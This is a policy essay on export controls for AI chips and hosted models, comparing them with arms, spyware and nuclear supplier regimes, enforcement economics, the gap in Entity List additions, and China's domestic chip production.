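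A rival developer can also use accounts for distillation, which means training its own model on the answers it collects. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic said some of the traffic came through commercial resellers who mixed it with other customers' requests.

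These are one company's allegations against its competitors, but they illustrate why detection is difficult. The reported totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Most of the questions would also look harmless, like the orders that Khan's suppliers received. Anthropic could detect the scheme only by linking accounts that were set up to look unrelated. Even then, it could not retrieve the answers already given. No one outside the accused companies knows how much their models improved as a result.

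### Resellers of spyware

Commercial spyware has a longer history of this kind of evasion. Companies sell it to police and intelligence agencies, which use it to break into phones and read their contents. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed in 2013 to control the systems that install and operate it. Israel's defence ministry licenses exports of NSO Group's Pegasus, the best-known product.

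Spyware is more like a hosted model than a rifle. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so customers need constant updates, which the supplier can withhold. Court papers released in 2024 showed that NSO had disconnected ten government customers for abusing its Pegasus spyware. The disconnections came too late for the people those customers had spied on, and NSO has long said that it does not monitor its customers' operations in real time.

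Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that brokers and resellers have reportedly helped the spyware trade grow despite export controls and trade bans. These intermediaries have local contacts and put another company's name on the contract. For example, Mexico's attorney general's office bought Pegasus in 2014 through a local firm, Grupo Tech Bull, for a reported $32 million.

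Resellers of spyware and of model accounts both make it harder to identify the final user. However, a spyware sale is worth millions, and the supplier usually has to install the system and train its operators, which gives it ample opportunity to learn who they are. If it does not know, it has probably chosen not to ask. Someone who buys a stolen model account needs no installation or training, and the developer may never have heard of the seller or the buyer.

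Governments can therefore put pressure on spyware vendors directly. BIS added NSO to the Entity List in November 2021, which restricted its access to American technology. Such a penalty makes little sense against an AI developer that is itself the resellers' victim. The resellers can use false names, and the easiest remedy, closing their accounts, lasts only until they open or steal others. Identity checks help mainly by making each replacement account harder to obtain.

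### Millions of users

The largest difference between hosted models and arms is scale. The State Department's Blue Lantern officials begin about 390 checks a year on foreign buyers. Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and each of them can make a different request every few minutes.

At that scale, even a very good monitor makes many mistakes. Suppose that a service has 100 million users and that 1,000 of them want help with serious attacks. A system that catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users will flag 990 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be dangerous. Spending ten minutes on each case would take staff nearly 17,000 hours.

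The developer can reduce false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more attackers. It can also block the answer automatically and leave the account open, which does little harm to an innocent user. Anthropic does something similar when it passes a doubtful request to a weaker model. An arms licensing officer has no such middle option, because a government cannot supply a rifle that fires only at permitted targets.

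Reddie points out that this arrangement makes private companies gatekeepers for a strategic technology, although their commercial interests do not always match the public's. A developer loses revenue when it closes a heavy user's account. A developer may also be too strict, and a customer it wrongly excludes has fewer rights than a company whose licence application BIS has refused.

The ability to withdraw a model is valuable, but a developer that does not know its customers cannot withdraw it selectively. In June Anthropic could stop all use within hours, but it needed two weeks of negotiation before even a chosen group could return. Mythos was the easier model to restore because it had few users and Anthropic had already vetted them. For the most dangerous abilities, a developer can limit access to a few hundred organisations and check each one much as an arms exporter would. Unlike the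 exporter, it can then monitor what they do. Applying the same scrutiny to a public service would require millions of ordinary people to prove who they are.

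## Enforcement: detection, penalties and political will

Licences and customer checks work on people who mean to obey the law. Others weigh the profit from a shipment against the risk of punishment. Governments can deter them by catching more offenders or imposing harsher penalties, but sometimes choose to do neither.

### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler earns a profit M on each shipment that gets through. If investigators catch a shipment, the smuggler earns nothing on it and pays a fine F. If the chance of that is p, the average gain per shipment is:

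(1 − p) × M − p × F

Someone who cares only about money should give up once this falls below zero, which happens when:

p > M ÷ (M + F)

Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, cite a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that dealers in China were selling servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 per cent above the standard price. A server sold at the upper figure, about $489,000, would normally cost $326,000, leaving a profit of $163,000 before shipping and any bribes.

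| What the smuggler loses if caught, besides the profit | Amount | Break-even chance of getting caught |
|---|---|---|
| The server only | $326,000 | 33% |
| A fine of twice the sale price | $978,000 | 14% |
| A fine of twice the sale price, and the server | $1,304,000 | 11% |
| A fine of four times the sale price | $1,956,000 | 8% |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can already fine a company twice the value of an unlawful transaction. David Peters, its head of enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that penalties could start at four times the value, Mangalorean reports. If BIS based fines on the price in the export papers instead of the price in China, both fines would be smaller. The chance of being caught at which smugglers break even would then rise to 20 per cent with the twofold fine and 11 per cent with the fourfold fine.

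These percentages depend on the mark-up, not on the price of the server. If the mark-up doubled to 100 per cent, a fine of twice the sale price would deter smugglers only if they had at least a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. Stricter enforcement probably raises the mark-up, because buyers who badly want the chips will pay smugglers more to take a larger risk. The higher mark-up then offsets part of the deterrent.

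Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 25 per cent of chip smuggling is detected. At that rate, a fine of twice the sale price should already have stopped the trade. One reason it has not is that detection does not always lead to a fine. If the government collected a fine for one in four detected shipments, the chance of a fine being paid on any smuggled shipment would be about 6 per cent, too low for even a fine of four times the sale price to deter smuggling.

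The formula also leaves out several factors, most obviously prison, which is the penalty most likely to frighten a trader with nothing to lose financially. A shell company such as Hao Global cannot pay a million-dollar fine, so a fine of four times the price is no worse for its owner than a fine of twice the price. A manufacturer risks losing much more than the fine, since BIS can take away its right to export. Some offenders are also out of reach. Lee and Li mention a Chinese distributor that reportedly sold nearly $400 million worth of these servers. Selling them is legal in China, so the distributor has almost no chance of being punished unless it travels abroad.

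Finally, the fine may fall on the wrong party. The company that BIS can reach is often the seller, which smugglers may have deceived. Even when the seller is guilty, its shareholders pay, while the employee who arranged the sale may keep the commission. In 2007 the Chinese state arms company NORINCO said it was giving up sales to Iran. It told American diplomats that the salesman in charge of those sales was angry about losing his bonuses and had caused trouble until the company's president stepped in.

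### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have generally found that people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, because someone who does not expect to get caught has little reason to think about the sentence. The formula does not reflect this difference, since doubling the chance of getting caught has about the same effect in it as doubling the fine. Research that applies the criminologists' findings to illicit trade in goods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons concludes that export controls and criminal penalties can deter only a limited amount of that trade, because so few offenders face enforcement.

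Export crime is particularly hard to detect because it has no victim to report it, the goods look ordinary, and the paperwork is usually complete. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from the March 2026 prosecution of three men accused of trying to send Nvidia servers to China through Thailand. When one worried that they had already mentioned China to other people, another allegedly replied: "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence against us." A longer maximum sentence would have done little to deter someone who believed that.

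Some sellers break export law without weighing the penalties, either because they do not know the law or because they support the buyer's cause. In 2026 BIS fined Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company that sold brushes used in chipmaking to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. According to Kharon (2026), a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, Coastal had no formal export compliance policy, and an executive said the company had not known that the sales were illegal. Advice would help sellers who do not know the law more than punishment would, but neither would do much to stop those who support the buyer's cause.

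Researchers on weapons-related trade therefore put more hope in removing opportunities for the crime. In the Thai case, the accused allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but one company's compliance controls caused the deal to collapse. A later order for 500 servers also failed. Stopping these sales did not require proving anything to a jury. Registers and location checks similarly make a lie harder to sustain, and they also raise the chance of getting caught.

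Detection may be getting harder in China. A lawyer told Kharon that, until recently, an exporter could require a Chinese distributor to name its customers. Since then, Beijing has told companies to ignore certain American sanctions, and distributors may now be less willing to do so.

### What BIS spends and collects

Peters told Congress that BIS collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in the financial year 2025, while its funding was about $191 million. That funding had to cover both licensing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use export. In a few weeks of 2025, Supermicro's co-founder allegedly helped to divert servers worth well over twice BIS's funding for the year.

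Congress has since given BIS another $44 million. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which Gerut says would double the workforce devoted to export controls. Avellar doubts that even this would give the agency enough resources for its work. The money should still raise the chance of detection, because it pays for agents and analysts.

The amount collected is a weak measure of deterrence, because a few large companies account for much of it. About a third of the 2025 total came from a $95 million settlement with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software. Cadence admitted that its employees had transferred sensitive technology to a Chinese university. American officials believe the university's supercomputers support simulations of nuclear explosions.

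In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. The company makes ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and Applied Materials feared that waiting for licences would put $1 billion a year of business at risk, according to Kharon. It began sending part-finished machines to its Korean subsidiary, which completed them and shipped them to China.

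Edwards (2026) reports in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that the company's trade staff believed a product "substantially transformed" in another country was no longer American. BIS replied that this test, which comes from customs law, appears nowhere in the export regulations. It counted 54 violations between March 2021 and June 2022 and imposed the maximum legal penalty. The company also agreed to two annual audits, and BIS said the senior executives responsible had left.

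Gerut puts the value of the goods at $126 million. Applied Materials keeps a little under half its revenue after production costs, so it probably earned about $60 million on the sales. On those figures, they made financial sense if the company thought the chance of getting caught was below about one in five. The fine equals about three months of the business it feared losing and less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue.

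Most fines are much smaller. Exyte, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million in January 2026 after its Chinese subsidiary caused goods worth $2.85 million to reach SMIC without a licence. Edwards notes that the maximum was over $5 million and that Exyte had reported itself. A discount for self-reporting makes sense, since BIS would otherwise learn of few such cases. But if the chance of detection stays low, Peters' fourfold fine would give a company that discovers an old mistake more reason to keep quiet, a risk Peters himself raised at the hearing.

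All of these companies have offices, bank accounts and reputations, which makes them easy to punish. None was accused of smuggling AI chips.

Private lawsuits may make carelessness more expensive for companies. Ukrainians injured by Russian missiles and drones have sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser in Texas, alleging that the companies allowed their components to be diverted. The companies argue that they did not make the sales themselves. As of May 2026, the court had not decided whether the case could go ahead. If such a claim succeeded, a manufacturer could owe damages for a diversion that BIS had never investigated.

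### Prison sentences

The Export Control Reform Act allows up to 20 years in prison for each wilful violation, but judges impose much shorter sentences. In June 2026, a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). American judges often add the extra day because it makes a prisoner eligible for early release for good conduct.

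An older chip case brought a harsher sentence. Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, received 63 months in prison and a $300,000 fine for scheming to obtain chips with military uses that went to China, according to the Justice Department's *Engineer Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Prison*. Hassan Al Gharawi received the same prison term but a $5,000 fine for conspiring to smuggle firearms to Iraq, according to the department's *Sugar Land man sentenced for role in conspiracy involving smuggling firearms*. In another Texas case, a man who tried to send dozens of guns hidden in water heaters to Honduras got 30 months.

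These cases are too few to show that judges treat chip smugglers leniently. Shih and Al Gharawi both went to trial, which usually leads to a longer sentence than a guilty plea does. The AI cases are also new, and the largest have not reached sentencing.

The delay between offence and sentencing weakens whatever deterrent the sentences provide. Ting-Wei Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. By then more than two years will have passed since the busiest weeks of the alleged scheme, and whoever received the chips will already have had much of the benefit.

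### Auditors and informers

If BIS accredited private auditors, as Avellar proposes, and exporters paid for the audits, the number of inspections could grow with sales even if Congress didn't raise the agency's budget.

An auditor chosen and paid by the company being audited has a reason to find nothing wrong. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. For half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. BIS could copy all three features. Random assignment would have been especially useful against the alleged Supermicro scheme, in which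 the conspirators had time to prepare a warehouse for inspectors they expected.

Paying insiders to report export violations would increase detection. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would give informers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, pays rewards in the same percentage range for reports of fraud and has given informers more than $2 billion since 2011.

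Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine should work well against chip smuggling, because large shipments need many helpers. Workers have to change labels, repack servers or build replicas, and most of them earn little from it. With a fine of $978,000 on a single server, a 30 per cent reward would be about $293,000, more than the $163,000 that the smugglers made. Every accomplice would then be a risk to the others. But the reward depends on the government collecting the fine, so an employee of a shell company with no assets would have little to gain by reporting it. The programme would also need to accept foreign whistleblowers, since much of the repacking happens in Asia.

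### Arms embargoes that governments ignored

More money and better detection achieve little if a government does not want to act on what it finds. Arms embargoes provide many examples, including some in which officials had excellent information.

In 1994 Croatia's president asked the American ambassador whether Washington would object if Iranian weapons passed through Croatia to the Bosnian army. A UN embargo, which the United States had voted for, prohibited such shipments. The Clinton administration told the ambassador to say he had no instructions. The Croatian government correctly took this as permission and let the weapons through. American officials thought the embargo was unfair to the Bosnians, because their Serb opponents had inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. But the officials did not want to break openly with European allies who had troops in Bosnia.

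A UN panel of experts reported in 2019 that Jordan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates had routinely supplied weapons to the two sides in Libya's civil war, in breach of the UN arms embargo and with little effort to hide where the weapons came from. In 2021 the panel called the embargo totally ineffective. The European Union sanctioned three carriers in 2020, a Turkish and a Jordanian shipping company and a Kazakh airline, but the Security Council punished none of the three governments.

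A supplier may also overlook retransfers by an ally. In 1992 the State Department's inspector general reported that a major recipient of American weapons had been passing on technology without permission since about 1983, and criticised the department for failing to act. Officials identified the country to reporters as Israel, which denied the accusation. Few officials wanted to begin enforcement because the penalty, a reduction in military aid to a close ally, was so large.

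In January 2016 an American court sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader, to nine years in prison for supplying Iran's nuclear programme with American dual-use pressure sensors. Prosecutors had also charged an Iranian, Seyed Jamili, with arranging the purchases, but eleven days before Cheng's sentencing the Obama administration dropped the charges against Jamili and 13 other fugitives as part of a prisoner exchange with Iran. The exchange brought Americans home, and Jamili might never have stood trial anyway. Even so, a procurement agent could conclude that his risk of punishment depended on his government's bargaining position.

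### The year without listings

Adding a company to the Entity List is one of the few penalties BIS can impose quickly and without a trial. According to Outlook India, a listing can cut a company off from American spare parts, software updates and intellectual property licences, as well as new goods. In March 2025 BIS added 80 organisations in one announcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called the list "one of many powerful tools" against foreign adversaries, Tom's Hardware reported.

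BIS made no additions to the Entity List for more than 13 months after 9 October 2025. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report from June, says that a committee of officials from several departments had approved more than 100 companies for listing in 2025, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. The companies included the AI developer DeepSeek and China's largest memory-chip maker, CXMT. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Kessler had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the gap, but said that it used the Entity List and other tools every day.

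The lesser-known companies on the unpublished list may have mattered more than the famous ones. Exporters had already read about DeepSeek, but they were much less likely to recognise the companies that allegedly supplied parts for Russian drones recovered in Poland, or the dozens identified for selling restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities. An honest supplier that screened one of these lesser-known companies would have found nothing and could have made the sale lawfully.

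BIS was still enforcing the law during the same months, and imposed some of its largest fines ever. But it fined American and European companies, in some cases for sales made five years earlier, while declining to list the Chinese companies that might be buying now. Fining Applied Materials carried little diplomatic risk, whereas listing CXMT might have led China to retaliate.

American agencies were disagreeing openly by November 2026. On 13 November the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained on television that Commerce had still not listed Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation since 2024. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had worked on the case for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia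 holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced the department's decisions, though nobody has published evidence that they did.

The gap ended on 23 November, when the US listed Megaspeed and six related companies. *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that one of the six was Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, which had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian business. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Earlier in the year, BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 chips to Alibaba itself. Each decision may have had a good reason, but together they make it hard for suppliers to guess what the government wants.

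In 2025 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended merging BIS, the Treasury's sanctions office and other agencies into a single body. The merger might settle some disputes over evidence and procedure, but it would not have ended the gap in listings if the White House wanted that gap.

### The case for restraint

Officials had a serious argument for holding back. The United States and China had agreed in Geneva in May 2025 to cut tariffs for 90 days while they negotiated. SGGP's *Chính quyền Mỹ lên kế hoạch đưa nhiều hãng sản xuất chip*, a Vietnamese news report from that month, says some American officials thought new export controls on important Chinese companies could damage the talks. China also dominates the supply of rare earths, which American carmakers, chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need. Losing those supplies could have hurt American defence production more than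 a hundred listings would have hurt China, particularly since a listed company can set up a new company.

Beijing welcomed the restraint. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party-controlled newspaper Global Times, described it as a positive signal that would help steady relations. The truce has lasted, and China's newest restrictions on rare earths remain suspended. Outsiders cannot know whether holding off on the listings contributed to this, because the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs and many other issues.

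The argument is stronger for a short pause before a negotiation than for one of 13 months. Each month gave unlisted companies more time to buy, and a later listing cannot bring the goods back. The delay also gave Beijing reason to treat future listings as something it could bargain away. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in May 2026, the American trade representative said they had held no new discussions on chip export controls, according to Kharon. If the administration was saving the listings to trade for a Chinese concession, it had not yet made that trade.

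### What transit countries stand to gain

Smuggling earns fees for forwarders, warehouses and banks in the countries that chips pass through, while any harm falls on the United States. Strict checks delay lawful cargo and may offend China, the largest trading partner of both Malaysia and Singapore. Singapore's government has said it is not legally obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but does not want companies to use the city to evade them. Singapore has a valuable position in the trade. In the financial year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2 per cent of its sales by value there.

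For years neither country lost much by being lenient, because the United States let companies send chips to both without a licence. In a September 2026 indictment of Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, American prosecutors described how smugglers used this. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that 27 servers with H100 chips went to Kuala Lumpur, supposedly for use in Malaysia. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged associates told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. The article does not say what the official did with this information.

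Both governments also have reasons to be strict. Malaysia wants its data-centre boom to continue, which requires a steady supply of American chips. Singapore promotes itself to foreign companies as a place where documents are reliable. It arrested three people over suspected chip diversion in early 2025 and is still investigating Megaspeed. But both governments have to consider how the United States and China will react. Prosecuting false customs declarations lets them act against smugglers without appearing to enforce American policy.

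Under the licence requirement of November 2026, smuggling now causes paperwork and delay for every company in Malaysia that wants to buy advanced chips, unless it qualifies for the exemption for American-owned firms. Law-abiding data-centre owners therefore have a reason to press their government for better policing. They would press harder if the US government set out what a country must do to get the requirement lifted.

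The United States made a similar threat in 2007. Dubai had been the main trading post of A. Q. Khan's network and a common route for American goods to Iran, and BIS proposed a new group of countries that would face tighter licensing because of the risk of diversion. The threat led the United Arab Emirates to pass its first comprehensive export-control law later that year, and BIS never put the country in such a group. Enforcement followed much more slowly. Nearly two decades later, a lawyer who specialises in export cases told Gerut that the Emirates were still among the usual stops for controlled American goods on their way to Russia or China.

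## Supplier agreements and substitutes: how long controls hold

A buyer needs a smuggler only when no lawful supplier will fill the order. If an American factory refuses to sell an army 5,000 rifles and a foreign factory accepts, the army still gets its rifles and the American factory loses the sale. Both governments might prefer that nobody sold the rifles, but each has a reason to approve the sale if it expects the other to do so. Blackford (2005) writes in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* that without supplier agreements, states felt that if they did not sell something, "someone else would".

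A buyer is more likely to find a willing supplier as the number of suppliers grows. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90 per cent chance of refusing a particular buyer. With three suppliers, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. With 50 suppliers it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent.

The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, counts more than 1,000 companies in about 100 countries that make small arms, ammunition or parts for them. Leading AI chips depend on far fewer companies. As Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC makes most of the best processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips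 that sit beside the processor and feed it data. An agreement among the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would therefore cover nearly every major supplier.

### The supplier groups

Governments have formed several groups to coordinate their refusals.

| Group | Period | Members | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 1949–1994 | 17 at the end | Weapons and dual-use goods for Communist countries |
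| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since the mid-1970s | 48 | Nuclear materials, equipment and related dual-use goods |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | 35 | Missiles, large drones and their components |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | 42 | Conventional weapons and dual-use goods |

All four work by consensus, and none is based on a treaty. Members agree on a list of items to control, write it into their own laws and make their own licensing decisions.

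CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the strictest of the supplier agreements. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and Australia, and they had a common enemy. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could veto it. Even so, between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. It told Japanese officials that the machines were a simpler model. A Norwegian company supplied the electronic controllers. CoCom had no penalties of its own, so the US Congress punished the companies by restricting their access to the American market.

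Seven countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Blackford explains that members tell each other when they refuse an export, so that a buyer cannot simply try another country. But members often judge the same buyer differently. Russia helped build Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant despite American objections, because it did not share the American view that Iran wanted nuclear weapons. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition of supply after heavy American lobbying.

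The group also took a long time to become useful. Stewart (2025) argues in *Finally a functional regime*, drawing on newly released archives, that the group was incomplete until the 1990s. It began to control dual-use goods only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

The Missile Technology Control Regime helped stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s. European companies supplied much of the technology until their governments tightened controls. Argentina ended the project in the early 1990s, partly because of American pressure and a new Argentine government. *Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) describes the regime's lasting weakness as a perception that countries with missiles use the regime against countries without them.

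A country outside these groups can become a supplier. North Korea sold missiles to Pakistan and received centrifuge technology in return. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, warned that such exchanges among developing countries could eventually make export controls irrelevant, because these countries could trade technologies they had mastered for others they lacked.

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom after the Cold War and included Russia from the start. No member can veto another's sales. Members report certain refusals to one another, but another member may still approve the same sale. Changes to the control lists require consensus, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been able to block proposals to control technology it wants, although most other members would like to use the rules against it.

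Some members have responded by acting outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology. The American control on AI chips has no equivalent on the Wassenaar lists. It depends on the reach of American law over foreign factories and on agreements with a few governments, such as the January 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment.

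### Twenty centrifuge programmes

Gas centrifuges are the best-studied test of whether suppliers can keep a technology from determined governments. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British studies. He concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-design centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop.

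Kemp and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. Kemp believes technology was a barrier in the 1950s but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary engineering had improved while a centrifuge good enough for making a bomb had become no harder to build. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 states built their enrichment facilities without outside help.

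Most of these countries never built a bomb. Kemp attributes their restraint mainly to good relations with countries such as the United States and a widespread view that nuclear weapons are illegitimate. He therefore wants governments to focus more on why states seek them. But he would keep some controls, because they still limit high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, as Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reports.

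Koch (2019) argues in *Frustration and Delay* that, by contrast, supply-side controls frustrate and delay nuclear programmes even when they do not prevent them. For example, France agreed to supply Pakistan with a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan then relied on centrifuges for its first weapons. Blackford (2005) observed that the established suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. He added that Iran and Libya might never have needed A. Q. Khan if controls had not worked at least partly.

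Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's help may even have slowed his customers. The drawings he stole were incomplete and showed a complicated design that its European owners had already abandoned, without explaining why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, whereas countries that designed their own simpler ones took an average of two. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was poor but did not test one based on a new design until 2009.

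Kemp, whose own research produced the six-year figure, gives export controls little credit. Pakistan might have finished sooner if it had ignored the stolen drawings and built something simple. Controls deserve more credit for the next stage, when Khan's customers had to order abroad the parts they could not make, and intelligence agencies learned to recognise the orders.

North Korea does not fit Montgomery's argument well. It chose a better Pakistani centrifuge design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. But its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's centrifuges did not make it happen sooner.

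### Denial, delay and cost

Kemp and Koch disagree in large part because they judge success differently. Kemp asks whether controls can deny a state the technology altogether, and for basic centrifuges his evidence that they cannot is strong. Koch asks whether controls delay the state. Controls can also succeed in a more limited way by raising the price, so that a buyer gets fewer items or gives up something else. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that traditional controls had little effect on newer suppliers such as North Korea, but might still slow weapons programmes or make them more expensive and politically harder to pursue.

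A delay is useful if somebody uses the time. Governments used Iran's delay to negotiate with it and sabotage its centrifuges.

A delay of the same length can matter more with AI chips than with centrifuges, provided that the best chips keep improving. A 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb, so a state that gets one forty years late still gains the most important capability. A company that gets a 2022 AI chip in 2026 is still four years behind, because its competitors have since bought better ones.

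### Electronics for Russia

Russia's imports since 2022 provide some of the clearest measurements of what controls cost a buyer. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other countries banned the sale of a wide range of electronics to Russia. That summer the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, reported finding at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and military systems. Most came from American companies, and many were ordinary chips also used in household or industrial equipment.

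Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" fell sharply at first, then recovered as traders in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates took over the supply. The KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, estimated that these imports were worth $8.8 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10 per cent below the pre-war level.

But Russia was paying much more for these goods. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese sellers' prices for export-controlled products rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere. If the prices of all the goods imported in 2023 had risen by 87 per cent, 90 per cent of the old spending would have bought only about 48 per cent of the old quantity (90 ÷ 187). This is a rough illustration, because the two studies cover different goods and years, but it shows why import values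 alone understate the effect of controls.

The controls on Russia failed if their purpose was to deny it weapons. Russian factories made more cruise missiles in 2023 than before the war, according to Ukrainian and Western estimates. The controls did raise Russia's costs, but an increase from $10 to $19 for a chip will not stop a government from building a million-dollar missile, because electronics make up a small part of the missile's price.

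Chips are a data centre's largest expense, so a mark-up on them raises its total costs much more than it would a missile factory's. An AI developer also needs thousands of the newest chips from a few companies, whereas a missile factory can often use an older chip that hundreds of distributors keep in stock. Russia's success in buying electronics is therefore weak evidence that China can buy all the AI chips it wants.

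### Making AI chips in China

China's best protection against American controls would be to make its own chips. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger, because Huawei's chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

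Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count, so including China's other AI chipmakers would not change the overall conclusion much.

Memory is the tightest limit for now. The United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production roughly as follows:

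| Memory in the chips | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei could not lawfully buy today, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during the year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggling gave Huawei ten times as much usable HBM as China makes in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

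The processors are also hard to make. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print finer patterns than the deep ultraviolet light (DUV) used in older machines. Chinese factories have no commercial EUV machines, so they expose each silicon wafer to DUV light several times to get a similar result. This takes longer and ruins more chips. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of the chips from SMIC, China's leading foundry, worked, compared with about 90 per cent at TSMC for the same class of chip.

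SMIC's best mass-produced chips have about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest generation. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at roughly half TSMC's density through 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by putting more silicon in each package and, from 2030, by stacking layers of circuits.

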